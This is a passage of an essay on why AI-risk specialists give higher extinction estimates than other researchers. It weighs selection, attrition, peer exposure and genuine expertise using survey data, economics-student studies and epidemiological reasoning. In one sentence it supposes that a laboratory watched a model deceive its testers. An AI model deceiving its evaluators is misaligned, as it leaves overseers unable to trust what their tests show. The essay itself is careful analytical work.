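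The economics courses affected some other students but not majors, so the courses can't explain the whole gap between the two groups, and a before-and-after study of majors alone would have missed the courses' effect. In AI risk, too, exposure might have little effect on people who came to the field already worried, and a much larger one on people who came for other reasons, such as an interesting technical problem or a good salary.

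Even a comparison over time depends on when the record starts. Bauman (2011) suggested that economics majors might have become less generous in high school, since other research had linked economics lessons before university to lower giving. If so, what looks like selection at university is the result of earlier exposure. Similarly, someone who was already worried when they took their first job in AI safety may have spent the previous five years reading the field's blogs and talking to its members online. In a survey that began on their first day at work, their worry would look like selection.

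A change in students after a course also doesn't show whether they learned something true or merely absorbed an attitude. Bauman and Rose allowed that students might give less to a group like WashPIRG "not because students become more selfish but because they become more educated". Robin Hanson, the economist who writes Overcoming Bias, complained that Bauman wanted to change how economists teach without arguing that they teach anything false. A commenter on Standup Economist thought the students had realised as they matured that the groups weren't worth funding. Bauman replied that this was harder to argue for ATN, since the students themselves would benefit from lower fees.

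### Teachers and peers

*Changing Minds* (Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer, 2025) uses a much larger dataset to separate the influence of teaching from that of the people students meet. The data are surveys of about 310,000 students at 477 American colleges, who reported their political views when they arrived and again when they graduated. The study compares students who started with similar views and intended to study similar subjects but ended up with different majors. Compared with studying natural sciences, studying the social sciences or humanities made students about 4 percentage points more likely to call themselves liberal or far left at graduation, and studying economics or business made them about 6 points less likely.

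Students with hidden differences could still have sorted themselves into different majors. As a check, Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer looked at colleges that had suddenly added places in economics and business, which changed what some students studied for reasons unrelated to their politics. Graduates of these colleges were also further to the right. Students in their data tended to choose subjects that suited their existing views and then moved further in the same direction, so both selection and exposure mattered.

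Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer then tried to find out what was changing students' minds. When the politics of the students in a programme changed from one year to the next, individual students' views at graduation did not. The researchers estimated that classmates could account for at most 10% of the effect. Lecturers seemed to matter more. In the humanities and social sciences, students in departments with more left-leaning staff started with the same views as students elsewhere but finished college further to the left. Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer concluded that the effect came mainly from teaching.

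If AI safety resembles a college major in this respect, its reading lists and senior figures may influence newcomers' estimates more than conversations with peers do. But the resemblance may be slight. Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer point out that peers have had more influence where contact is more intense, such as in shared housing, and a small field whose members work and socialise together may be more like a student residence than a lecture course.

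Teaching can also change students' views for reasons other than the knowledge they gain. During college, students in the social sciences and humanities became more supportive of national healthcare, while those in economics and business became less supportive. Experts had taught both groups for several years. Each group may have learned real but partial evidence, or one or both may have absorbed their teachers' politics, but if there is a right answer about healthcare, they can't both have been moving towards it.

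### Who answers the surveys

Selection by response matters most for the ESPAI, because its results are the usual evidence of what ordinary AI researchers think. In 2023, 15% of the researchers the organisers reached took part. To attract people with no particular interest in the subject, the organisers described the survey only as being about the future of AI progress, offered $50 for a survey they expected to take about 16 minutes, and sent several reminders. They had first tested the payment on a small group, in which people offered money were substantially more likely to reply.

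The journal version by Grace and colleagues uses public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Most of these characteristics were not significantly associated with respondents' answers. Women expected less extreme outcomes in either direction, but only about one in ten of the people invited were women.

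The shortage of replies from Asia may even have lowered the survey's estimates, because AI Impacts reports that respondents who took their first degree there gave higher risk estimates than the rest.

However, you can't tell from a CV whether a researcher fears AI. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, acknowledges in the AI Impacts FAQ that members of the AI safety community are probably more likely to take part. A few people wrote to make sure that colleagues interested in safety had received an invitation.

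She thinks they are too few to matter. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and members of the safety community would presumably be among them. Even if all of these respondents had taken the survey because they were worried and had given estimates above the median, removing them would lower the median only to what is now about the 45th percentile. Respondents who had thought about the subject a little or very little also gave a median estimate of 5%, the same as the whole sample. Few people seem to have quit in protest, since 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey.

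These are good reasons to think that committed safety researchers did not produce the 5% median. They are weaker evidence against milder forms of selection. A researcher who has never thought hard about extinction may still be somewhat uneasy about AI, and so be a little more willing to spend 15 minutes answering questions about its future than a colleague who finds such speculation pointless. In 2024 the organisers gave people who declined a link to explain why. Only 12 used it, and two of them mentioned the effects of such research among their reasons. One objection was that such surveys help campaigns to slow AI down, and another was that long-term risks take attention away from present problems. Twelve people out of many thousands are too few to show how common such motives were.

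When few people respond to a survey, their answers alone put only loose limits on what everyone invited would have said. In the 2024 wave, about 10% of those invited replied, and 51% of the answers to the extinction questions were 10% or higher. Among everyone invited, the share of such answers could be anywhere from about 5%, if no nonrespondent would have given one, to about 95%, if all of them would have.

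Neither extreme is realistic, so it is more useful to ask how large the bias would have to be to change the result. The table assumes that researchers with estimates of 10% or more were more likely to reply than those with lower estimates.

| How much more likely worried researchers were to reply | True share with estimates of 10% or more |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 51% |
| Twice as likely | 34% |
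| Three times as likely | 26% |
| Nine times as likely | 10% |

Worried researchers could plausibly have been twice as likely as others to answer the survey, which would put the median researcher below 10%. A ninefold difference is hard to believe, because the invitation didn't mention risk. We can therefore be fairly confident that a substantial minority of AI researchers take the danger seriously, but less sure of the exact median. The rise in the median from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024 is also uncertain, because the response rate fell from 15% to 10%. If the people who dropped out were mostly indifferent to the risk, part of the rise came from the change in who answered.

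However, response bias in the ESPAI would not explain why specialists are more worried than other AI researchers. If worried people are over-represented in that survey, the typical researcher's estimate is lower than the published one, and the gap between researchers and specialists is larger than it appears. Response bias could create the gap only if it were worse in surveys of specialists. This might be true of the poll at the Summit on Existential Security, which covers only the 59 attendees who let the organisers publish their answers.

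### Selection on good judgement

The main reply to the selection argument is that selection doesn't show the specialists are wrong. Most people who study volcanoes thought volcanoes were dangerous before they started, and they were right. If people joined the field because they had judged the arguments about AI risk well, their higher estimates deserve extra weight.

Almost any group can claim that its members hold their views because they judged the arguments well. A theist who specialises in philosophy of religion can say that she entered the field because she found the arguments for God convincing. An economics student who doesn't give to a campaign can say that he already understood its faults. Most people believe that they judged the arguments well, so when people who work on AI risk make this claim, it needs evidence that doesn't come from them.

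It would help to know that entrants were already better judges than other people on questions unrelated to AI before they joined. A record of accurate predictions, or of changing their minds when the evidence went against them, would be a better sign of this than intelligence, which is not enough on its own because clever people are also good at finding arguments for what they already believe. It would also help to know that the arguments came first, and that people with friends in the field or an anxious temperament were not much more likely to find the arguments convincing than equally careful people without either.

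Even that would leave out the able people who read the same arguments and decided to do something else. In an invented example, 200 people study the case for AI risk carefully, 100 of them good judges and 100 poor ones. Among the good judges, 30 are convinced, estimate the risk at 30% and join the field, while the other 70 estimate it at 5% and stay out. Among the poor judges, 10 estimate it at 30% and join, and 90 estimate it at 5% and stay out.

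The field has selected for good judgement, since three-quarters of the people in it are good judges, compared with half of those who considered joining. But the average estimate within the field is 30%, and the average among all 100 good judges is 12.5%. An outsider who wants to rely on good judgement should be closer to 12.5%, because each of the 70 good judges who weren't convinced counts as much as each of the 30 who were. The average among the poor judges is 7.5%, so the arguments still persuaded good judges more often, which is a reason to be more worried than the average person but not to adopt the field's estimate.

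For the outsider to go all the way to 30%, the arguments would have to have convinced nearly all the good judges who studied them. Some of those convinced would not have joined the field, because they had other commitments or couldn't find a job, and their estimates would have to count too. The best place to look for them, and for good judges who weren't convinced, is outside the field, among people who have no career at stake and have read the arguments as carefully as the specialists. An even better test would be to ask able people to study the case, whether or not it interested them, and compare their estimates before and after, as Bauman and Rose did with students' donations.

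## What each explanation predicts

In a hypothetical survey of people who work on AI risk, newcomers give an average risk estimate of 10%, and veterans with ten years in the field give 19%. At least three different histories could explain this difference, though many people would take it as a sign that the work teaches something.

In the expertise history, 100 people enter the field with a risk estimate of 10%, and each raises it to 19% because of what they learn. A single finding that doubled their odds would be nearly enough.

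In the attrition history, nobody learns anything. Fifty people enter with estimates of 1% and fifty with estimates of 19%, so the average is also 10%. Over the ten years, the fifty who gave 1% lose interest and take other jobs. The fifty who remain still give 19%.

In the exposure history, 100 people enter the field with an estimate of 10% and drift to 19% because that is the usual estimate among their colleagues. They would have drifted to 4% if they had joined a community where that was the usual estimate.

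A survey at a single date finds the same averages in each case. Individual answers distinguish attrition from the other histories only because the example is so simple. Under attrition, half of the newcomers answer 1% and half answer 19%, while in the other histories all of them answer 10%. If 50 people instead entered at 1% and 50 at 19%, and good evidence then persuaded the 50 doubters, the spread of answers would be the same as under attrition, among both newcomers and veterans. Comparing the numbers of newcomers and veterans doesn't settle it either. Attrition leaves half as many veterans as there were entrants, but a growing field has fewer veterans than newcomers even if nobody leaves.

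The three histories also assume that today's newcomers resemble the veterans when they joined. If the field was small and obscure ten years ago, perhaps only people who already estimated 19% would have considered a career in it. Once it had money and prestige, it may have started to attract people who estimated 10%. The survey would again find 10% among newcomers and 19% among veterans, although nobody had left or changed their mind.

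*Heterogeneity and State Dependence* examines the same problem in labour economists' data on women's employment. Women who have worked before are more likely to be working now. Working may have changed them or their prospects (state dependence), or they may have differed from other women all along (heterogeneity).

### Telling the histories apart

Each history makes a different prediction about facts that a survey at one date doesn't collect.

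| History | Change in the people who stayed | Entry estimates of the people who left | Estimate after the same training where 4% is normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Up 9 points | 10%, if anyone leaves | 19% |
| Attrition | None | 1%, against 19% for those who stayed | 1% or 19%, as on entry |
| Exposure | Up 9 points | 10%, if anyone leaves | 4% |

Surveying the same people twice reveals attrition, because departures change the group's average without changing anyone's estimate. A questionnaire from people's first week would work nearly as well if somebody compared the answers of those who later left with the answers of those who stayed. Neither method separates expertise from exposure, because both explanations predict a rise of 9 points and differ only in what would have happened among different colleagues. Separating them requires finding people who read the same papers and did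 the same kind of research among colleagues with a different usual estimate.

*Political Economists Are Neither Selfish Nor Indoctrinated* (Frey and Meier, 2001) shows how much it matters to follow the same people. Every semester the University of Zurich asked its students whether they would pay a few francs into two funds, one for needy students and one for foreign students. The data covered 96,783 decisions by 28,586 students. About 62% of economics students gave to at least one fund, compared with 69% of other students, and the gap existed before the economics students had attended any lectures.

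Economics students also seemed to become less generous later in their degree. Those in the main stage, which starts after about two years, were 6.7 percentage points less likely to give, beyond the change seen in other students at that stage. Teaching could explain this, but many students fail the exam that leads to the main stage, so the drop could also reflect which students remain. When Frey and Meier compared each student only with their own earlier decisions, the drop was no longer distinguishable from zero. That comparison used only the 7,129 students who had changed their decision at least once, since the others had no change to study.

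A follow-up can still mislead if the researchers lose touch with people who leave. Suppose 100 people enter the field with a risk estimate of 10%, and after ten years of study half of them have moved down to 1% and the other half up to 19%. Those at 1% leave. Everyone still in the field has risen by 9 points, as in the expertise history, but the average among all 100 is still 10%. Researchers couldn't detect this from the leavers' entry estimates, which were 10% like everyone else's. They would need to ask the leavers again when they leave, or later.

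In occupational medicine, this problem is called the healthy worker survivor effect. *Metalworking fluids and cancer mortality in a US autoworker cohort (1941–2015)* explains that the workers least susceptible to a hazard stay in the job longest and so accumulate the most exposure, which makes the hazard look weaker than it is. Departures can even reverse the apparent relationship between exposure and harm. *Health status of male steel workers at an electric arc furnace* found lower overall mortality among the more exposed men and attributed this to frail workers leaving early.

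Even a complete record of everyone's estimates would not by itself show why they differ. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, considered two friends who both jump off a bridge. One may have copied the other, they may have become friends because both love thrills, or the bridge may be falling down. Shalizi and Thomas proved that if an unobserved trait affects both whom people befriend and what they do later, separating influence from selection in observational data requires strong assumptions or knowledge of the trait.

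In AI risk the trait might be a readiness to believe in hidden dangers. People who have it might enter the field with a risk estimate of 10%, make friends with one another, and reach 19% ten years later, but their estimates would have risen just as much if they had never joined. A follow-up would show a rise after entry, and each person's rise would match their friends', but neither their work nor their friends would have caused it. Shalizi and Thomas note that researchers could solve the problem by observing either the traits that shape people's later behaviour or the traits that lead them to form ties. A survey could therefore ask applicants, before they join, how they came to the subject and why they chose this group. Organisations that turn away good applicants for lack of money could also ask those applicants for their estimates some years later.

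### The predictions side by side

Attrition is one kind of selection, but it doesn't explain why the people who stayed had higher estimates. The table therefore separates selection for worry from selection for good judgement, since only selection for good judgement is a reason to give their estimates extra weight.

| Pattern | Expertise | Selection on worry | Selection on good judgement | Exposure |
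|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose-response | Steady rise | Rise if the less worried keep leaving | Rise if poor judges keep leaving | Rise up to the local norm |
| Convergence of independently trained experts | Yes, if the evidence is strong | Similar from the start, with no narrowing | Similar from the start, and similar to good judges outside | Only within a community |
| Stability across subfields | High | Low | High | High only where subfields mix |
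| Clustering by community | Weak among people with equal knowledge | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Timing of change | After entry, following evidence | Before entry | Before entry, on reading the arguments | After entry, following company |
| Accuracy | Better on AI, and improving with work | No better | Better on most subjects, even before entry | No better, with shared errors |

**Dose-response.** If the evidence is alarming on balance, expertise makes risk estimates rise steadily with years of work, because each year brings more of that evidence. Selection on worry also produces a steady rise if less worried people keep leaving each year. Without departures, it produces only a jump between outsiders and entrants. Selection on good judgement works the same way if poor judges leave sooner than good ones and tend to have lower estimates. Under exposure, estimates rise with time spent among worried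 colleagues and level off at the local norm.

**Convergence.** Expertise makes the estimates of people who trained separately converge only if the evidence is strong, as it was for the economist and the programmer. Worried people who enter the field in different countries may also give similar estimates, because they were selected in the same way, but their estimates won't move closer as they work. Good judges should agree with one another because they responded to the same arguments, and they should agree equally well with good judges who read the arguments and chose another career. Exposure pulls people's estimates towards those of their colleagues, so estimates converge only among people who have some contact.

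People can easily agree because they got their information from the same source. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gives an extreme example. Estimates from the middle 90% of the language models tested ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, while the middle 90% of answers from 1,321 AI researchers ranged from 0% to 70%. The models' estimates are probably so similar because developers train the models on much the same text, which is a reason to treat them as closer to one opinion than to many.

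**Subfields.** Expertise predicts similar estimates in subfields that share most of their evidence. Selection on worry predicts different estimates, because campaigning for a ban on advanced AI attracts more frightened people than an intriguing mathematics problem does. Selection on good judgement predicts little difference, unless some subfields recruit much better judges than others. Exposure predicts similar estimates if members of different subfields share offices and conferences, and allows the estimates to diverge if they don't.

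**Communities.** Expertise predicts that estimates will cluster little by community among people with the same knowledge. Selection on worry predicts a lot of clustering, because people who fear the same thing seek one another out. Selection on good judgement predicts clustering only to the extent that some communities attract more good judges than others. Exposure predicts strong clustering, because people would be getting their estimates from their community.

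Estimates can also cluster because people have seen the same evidence. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes environmental confounding, in which people with ties to one another also share surroundings that affect them all. For example, the members of one laboratory may all raise their estimates in the same month because they watched the same model deceive its testers. Outsiders who hadn't seen the deception might suspect groupthink.

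**Timing.** If expertise is the explanation, people change their estimates after they enter the field, in response to what they learn. People selected for worry were already worried before they entered and have no particular reason to change afterwards. People selected for good judgement also changed their minds before they entered, but they did so when they read the arguments, and a survey at the time could have recorded the change. If exposure is the explanation, people's estimates move toward the views of the people around them after they enter, so the change should reverse if they join a more sceptical group. The audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had high estimates before anyone spoke, which fits either kind of selection.

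If expertise raises the estimates, specialists should forecast developments in AI better than equally able outsiders, and experienced specialists should do better than new ones. If worried people are more likely to enter the field, they should have no such advantage, and they may expect bad news too often. If the field selects people with good judgement, they should forecast well on subjects unrelated to AI, and should have done so before they joined. If people adopt their colleagues' estimates, they should be no more accurate than those colleagues and should err in the same direction.

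Knowing a subject doesn't guarantee accurate probability estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgements of 272 specialists, acknowledges that they may be less well calibrated than forecasters with a track record. A person is well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. The study also warns that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more concerned than experts in general. Expertise and selection could therefore both have influenced the estimates of these 272 people.

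### How far a pattern should move an opinion

Most of the patterns in the table fit more than one explanation, so finding one of them is rarely decisive. Bayes' rule tells us how much it should count. For two rival explanations, expertise and selection,

odds after = odds before × (probability of the pattern if expertise is right ÷ probability of the pattern if selection is right)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Diagnostic patterns have a ratio far from 1. Even a striking pattern provides almost no evidence if its ratio is near 1.

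Suppose a reader thinks the two explanations are equally likely. If expertise is right, the probability of seeing a dose-response pattern might be 0.8 rather than 1, because surveys are noisy and the evidence may be mixed. If selection is right, it might be 0.6, since departures are common and often produce a rise. The ratio is then 1.33, so seeing the pattern should raise the reader's probability for expertise from 50% to 57%. A pattern with a probability of 0.8 under expertise and 0.1 under selection has a ratio of 8 and should raise it from 50% to 89%.

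More surveys don't necessarily help distinguish the explanations. It would take more than seven independent patterns with a ratio of 1.33 to provide as much evidence as one with a ratio of 8, and seven surveys that find the same dose-response are not independent. If departures caused the rise in one survey, they would cause it in the others too.

The reader would learn more from finding no dose-response than from finding one. With the same numbers, the probability of finding no rise is 0.2 under expertise and 0.4 under selection, so the reader's confidence in expertise should fall from 50% to 33%. Finding a rise would increase it only to 57%.

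A dose-response is even weaker evidence when there are more than two explanations, as there are in practice. The next table starts with a 25% probability for each of the four explanations, and each row shows the updated probabilities after learning one finding. All the probabilities are guesses. A rise in estimates at a single date has a probability of 0.8 under either expertise or exposure and 0.6 under either kind of selection. A rise in the same people's estimates after entry has a probability of 0.8 under either expertise or exposure and 0.1 under either kind of selection. A rise in the same people's estimates even though their colleagues were sceptical has a probability of 0.8 under expertise and 0.1 under each of the other three.

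| What the reader learns | Expertise | Selection on worry | Selection on good judgement | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans give higher estimates than newcomers | 29% | 21% | 21% | 29% |
| The same people raised their estimates after entry | 44% | 6% | 6% | 44% |
| The same people raised them among sceptical colleagues | 73% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

The difference between newcomers' and veterans' risk estimates barely shifts the reader's probability for expertise from 25%. A reader who thinks few people leave the field could give the rise from newcomers to veterans a probability of 0.2 under selection. Expertise would then be at 40%, but so would exposure, because assumptions about departures don't change how likely one is relative to the other.

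### What epidemiologists learned about gradients

Epidemiologists often have to decide whether something causes a disease without being able to run an experiment, so they have argued for decades about dose-response, the pattern in which more exposure goes with more disease. It is one of nine things to consider that Austin Bradford Hill, the British statistician who with Richard Doll linked smoking to lung cancer, listed in his lecture *The Environment and Disease* (1965). Among doctors who didn't smoke, the yearly death rate from lung cancer was 0.07 per 1,000. It was 0.57 among those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 for 15 to 24, and 2.27 for 25 or more. Hill thought that this rise "adds a very great deal" to the simple comparison of smokers with non-smokers.

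He wrote that none of the nine considerations could give "indisputable evidence" for or against a cause, and that the fundamental question was whether some other answer was at least as likely. He also raised the problem of selection in discussing timing. If tuberculosis is common in some occupation, the work may promote infection, or the people who choose that work may be more prone to the disease or already have it.

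One thing can rise steadily with another without being caused by it. Rothman and Greenland (2005) point out in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* that Down syndrome becomes steadily more common with birth rank, but birth rank doesn't cause it. Mothers are older when they have their later children, and the risk rises with the mother's age. Similarly, risk estimates could rise with years spent working on AI risk because people who were more worried at the start stay longer.

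*Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) reviews Hill's list in the light of newer methods and concludes that a dose-response gradient may add less than people commonly assume, because it "can easily arise from confounding" (some other factor that goes along with the dose). The paper notes that a gradient still raises the rating under GRADE, the most widely used system for rating medical evidence.

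The smoking gradient is convincing because it is hard to think of anything else that could produce it. Hill argued that a rival cause would have to be tied very closely to the number of cigarettes people smoke, so researchers should be able to detect it easily. A gradient of the same shape in AI risk estimates deserves less weight because it has an obvious rival cause. People do take up work on AI risk because they expect a catastrophe, whereas hardly anyone takes up smoking because they expect to get lung cancer.

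A gradient can decide between two explanations when they predict different gradients. Rothman and Greenland describe a dispute about why women who took oestrogen after the menopause had far more cancer of the womb lining. One theory was that oestrogen caused the cancer, in which case the risk should tend to increase with longer use. Critics suggested that oestrogen caused bleeding, which sent women to a doctor, who then found cancers that would otherwise have gone unnoticed for longer. In that case the excess should be greatest among women who had only just started, because the bleeding tends to begin early. The association with recent use was the same in long-term and short-term users, which ruled out early detection as the explanation for all but a small fraction of the cases. This flat result didn't quite fit the causal theory either, but it was much further from the critics' prediction.

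Some real causes have effects that don't rise steadily with dose. DES, a drug linked to a rare vaginal cancer, seems to have a threshold effect, perhaps because every dose doctors gave was large enough to have the full effect. If AI risk arguments have a similar threshold, someone who has understood the argument about instrumental convergence might raise their estimate sharply and then keep it there, however many more papers they read. Rothman and Greenland conclude that an irregular curve refutes only theories specific enough to predict a regular one. Anyone using dose-response as a test therefore has to specify in advance the shape they expect.

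Repeating a survey can repeat its bias, as an example retold by Hill shows. Researchers ask hospital patients about recent troubles at home, and compare people with a perforated ulcer, who must come in at once, with people who have a hernia and can wait. Hernia patients tend to put off their operation during a family crisis, so the researchers will find more crises among the ulcer patients every time they repeat the study. Hill put more weight on similar results from quite different methods. In AI risk, a dose-response relationship in one survey of authors, together with a rise in the same people's risk estimates over time, would be stronger evidence than a dose-response relationship in four surveys of authors.

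Shimonovich and colleagues also recommend a check that would be easy to add to surveys of AI risk. When researchers suspect that a hidden factor explains an association, they can look at an outcome that the factor would affect but the supposed cause would not. In the paper's hypothetical example, drinking and tuberculosis might be associated only because overcrowded housing leads to both. Overcrowding also spreads head lice, and alcohol doesn't, so if drinkers still have more lice after researchers adjust for overcrowding, the adjustment has probably failed.

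The equivalent in AI risk would be a disaster that the work teaches nothing about, such as a supervolcano eruption. If veterans also give much higher estimates than newcomers for supervolcanoes, an anxious temperament or a general habit of giving high numbers probably accounts for part of the difference in their AI estimates. If both groups give the same estimates, temperament becomes a less likely explanation, though some people may be anxious about technology in particular.

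### Mixtures of causes

Several causes probably operate at once. Suppose 40 people enter the field with an estimate of 4% and 60 with an estimate of 14%, which again makes an average of 10%. The 40 leave. The 60 who stay raise their estimates by 3 points because of evidence and by 2 more because of their colleagues, and end at 19%. The 9-point difference between newcomers and veterans then consists of 4 points from departures, 3 from evidence and 2 from colleagues. An outsider at 10% who wants to follow only the evidence should move to about 13%, well short of the veterans' 19%.

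Research on economics students suggests that both explanations often apply at once. A survey of more than 500 students by Espín and co-authors found that economics students were already more self-interested than others in their first year, but only senior economics students were more likely to think that people would refuse to work if unemployment benefits went up. Espín and co-authors interpret this to mean that students choose economics because of their preferences and pick up beliefs from the course. However, the survey compared different students at one date, so the difference in beliefs could have arisen because students who thought otherwise had left. If the interpretation is right, studies of how much students donate, such as those by Frey and Meier and by Bauman and Rose, may underestimate how much a field can change its members' beliefs, including their estimates of AI risk.

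Adding up points also assumes that each cause works separately, and often it doesn't. Rothman and Greenland give an invented example in which the yearly rate of head and neck cancer per 100,000 people is 1 among those who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke and 12 among those who do both. If the people who do both didn't smoke, their rate would be 3, so smoking accounts for 75% of their cancers. If they didn't drink, their rate would be 4, so drinking accounts for 67%. The shares add up to more than 100% because some of the cancers needed both causes.

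The same can happen with worry and evidence. A finding that doubles the odds moves someone who starts at 10% to 18%, but someone who starts at 2% only to 4%. Without the evidence, the first person would still be at 10%, which is 8 points lower. With the evidence but a starting estimate of 2%, they would be at 4%, which is 14 points lower. These differences add up to 22 points, more than the whole estimate. The question of what share of a specialist's worry is due to selection may therefore have no single answer. It is clearer to ask what the specialist would think without the evidence, or what an outsider would think with it.

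### If expertise lowers the estimate

If the evidence is instead reassuring, as some machine-learning researchers believe, selection can hide what people learn. Suppose that studying the subject halves the odds for everyone, both the 50 people who enter at 1% and the 50 who enter at 19%. The first 50 fall to 0.5% and leave. The others fall to 10.5% and stay, because they still think the danger is worth their time. In a survey, newcomers would average 10% and veterans 10.5%, so experience would seem to make little difference, even though everyone who studied the subject had roughly halved their estimate.

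A flat curve can also come from combining two kinds of experience that have opposite effects. More experience in safety may raise estimates while more experience in ML lowers them, and a survey that asks only for years of work in AI will mix the two. Field found that the least worried experts knew least about safety. We would expect this if the two kinds of knowledge had opposite effects, but also if people who aren't worried see no reason to read about safety. Hill noted that it is often hard to find a satisfactory measure of the dose when studying gradients. For AI risk, a survey would at least have to measure the two kinds of experience separately.

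A change in risk estimates with experience is more informative when it goes against the prevailing view in the workplace. In a safety organisation, sceptics tend to leave and those who stay are influenced by worried colleagues. Both effects push estimates up, so a rise with experience is weak evidence that the work itself makes people more worried. A fall would be much stronger evidence that the work makes them less worried, because it would happen despite both effects. In a laboratory of sceptics, a researcher who becomes more sceptical over the years may only be fitting in, but if researchers there become more worried the longer they study the subject, their colleagues' influence can't easily explain it.

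## Whether estimates rise with depth of work

If studying AI risk teaches people that the danger is large, researchers who have studied it more should give higher risk estimates. Two surveys allow a rough check. The 2023 ESPAI asked AI researchers how much they had thought about very advanced AI, and Field's survey of 111 AI experts measured how well they knew the main ideas of AI safety. In both, respondents with more of this background were more worried, but only slightly. One published table shows a much steeper rise, but it can't be correct.

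### Researchers who have thought more about advanced AI

The ESPAI asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median risk estimate of 9%, compared with 5% for those who answered "a little" or "very little". The first group's odds are slightly less than double the second's, which is about the effect of a single finding on the economist and the programmer in the invented example.

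The question only loosely measures how deeply someone has engaged with AI safety. A person who has spent years thinking about robots and unemployment could truthfully answer "a great deal" without having read anything about losing control of AI. Grace and colleagues also warned, in discussing a related result, that the direction of causation is unclear. They wrote that thinking more about a topic presumably improves people's predictions, but that people may think a lot about it because they are already concerned.

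The difference disappears in the median answers to the ESPAI question in which respondents divided 100% among five long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task.

| Long-run effect | Thought more about it | Thought less about it |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as rapid growth in human flourishing | 15% | 10% |
| On balance good | 25% | 30% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% |
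| On balance bad | 15% | 12% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% |

Respondents who had thought more gave a higher probability to an extremely good outcome, but the same probability to an extremely bad one. One possible reason is that the question about these outcomes told them to assume that very capable machines would exist, while the question about extinction did not. People who have thought a lot about such machines may be more confident that someone will build them. That would raise their estimate of the chance of extinction even if they were no more pessimistic about what happens afterwards. The medians may also hide a real difference, because so many people answer in round numbers that two quite different groups can both have a median of 5%.

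### An impossible table

The steeper rise comes from a table about the same five-way question. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues reported that 71% of people who had thought more put the probability of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. If this were right, it would be the strongest evidence from any survey of AI researchers that risk estimates rise with the amount of thought.

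However, this group's median answer was 5%, and it would have to be above 10% if 71% of the group gave answers above 10%. Both figures describe the same people answering the same question, so at least one is wrong.

The total for the whole survey suggests that the 71% is the error. According to AI Impacts, 2,704 people answered the question, and 38% of them, about 1,028 people, put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. If the 71% were correct, then given the table's group sizes, almost none of those 1,028 people could come from the other groups.

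| Amount of thought | People | Share above 10% | Number above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little or very little | 621 | 34% | 211 |
| A lot or a great deal | 1,113 | 71% | 790 |
| Everyone else | 970 | at most 3% | at most 27 |
| All respondents | 2,704 | at most 38% | at most 1,028 |

"Everyone else" should mostly be people who had thought about the subject a moderate amount. It would be very strange if 34% of those who had thought little and 71% of those who had thought a lot gave answers above 10%, but only 3% of the people in between did. The middle group's true share would have to be even lower, because the 38% includes everyone who answered exactly 10%.

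The same table's row for extremely good outcomes also conflicts with the medians. It shows 68% of those who had thought less giving estimates above 10%, although their median was exactly 10%, and 41% of those who had thought more doing so, although their median was 15%. Someone may have swapped the two columns, since swapping them back would fix this row. That wouldn't fix the row for extremely bad outcomes, because 71% of either group can't have given estimates above 10% if both medians are 5%.

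The peer-reviewed version by Grace and colleagues, published in October 2025, repeats the table unchanged and uses the pattern to answer an objection. In another study, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of the odds of rare events. AI researchers might also give much lower estimates if they were used to thinking about small probabilities. Grace and colleagues reply that the respondents who had thought most about AI risks, and so had most practice with such probabilities, gave higher estimates. The medians of 9% and 5% for extinction still support that reply, but much more weakly than 71% and 34% would.

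Grace and colleagues have published the anonymised answers, so anyone could correct the table. Until someone does, it is safest to ignore the 71% and 34% figures and rely on the medians.

### How small the difference may be

A small shift in opinion can also produce a difference as large as that between medians of 5% and 9%. In the 2023 survey, 47% of respondents to the general question about extinction gave 10% or more, although the median was 5%. Few people choose 6%, 7% or 8%, so if another three or four respondents in every hundred had said 10%, the median would have risen to about 10%.

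By a rough calculation, the real difference between those who had thought a lot and those who had thought little would be 5 to 13 percentage points, rather than the 37 in the faulty table. This assumes that the 9% comes from the general question, that the table's group sizes are right, and that the share of people giving 10% or more rises steadily with how much they had thought. A median of 9% means that about half of those who had thought a lot gave 10% or more. For the share in the whole sample to be 47%, the share among those who had thought little must then have been between about 37% and 45%.

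Very mild selection could produce a difference of this size. Of 1,000 respondents, 470 would have estimates of 10% or more and 530 would have lower ones. Suppose 205 people in each group had thought a lot about advanced AI, which is 44% of the more worried group and 39% of the other. The median estimate among those 410 people would then be close to 10%. Worried people are plausibly slightly more likely to think about a subject, even if thinking about it never changes anyone's mind.

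All these answers date from October 2023. The median for all respondents had doubled by the end of 2024, so the difference between the groups may have changed as well.

### Familiarity with the ideas of AI safety

Field asked more directly about knowledge of AI safety. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and about 10% replied. Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety, from 0 ("never heard of it") to 4 ("know it well"). These included instrumental convergence, scalable oversight, and coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

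Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", with a correlation of −0.23 (0 would mean no relationship, and −1 a perfect inverse one). Familiarity therefore accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers, although Field's conclusion describes the link between unfamiliarity and lack of concern as strong. With 111 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be between −0.05 and −0.40.

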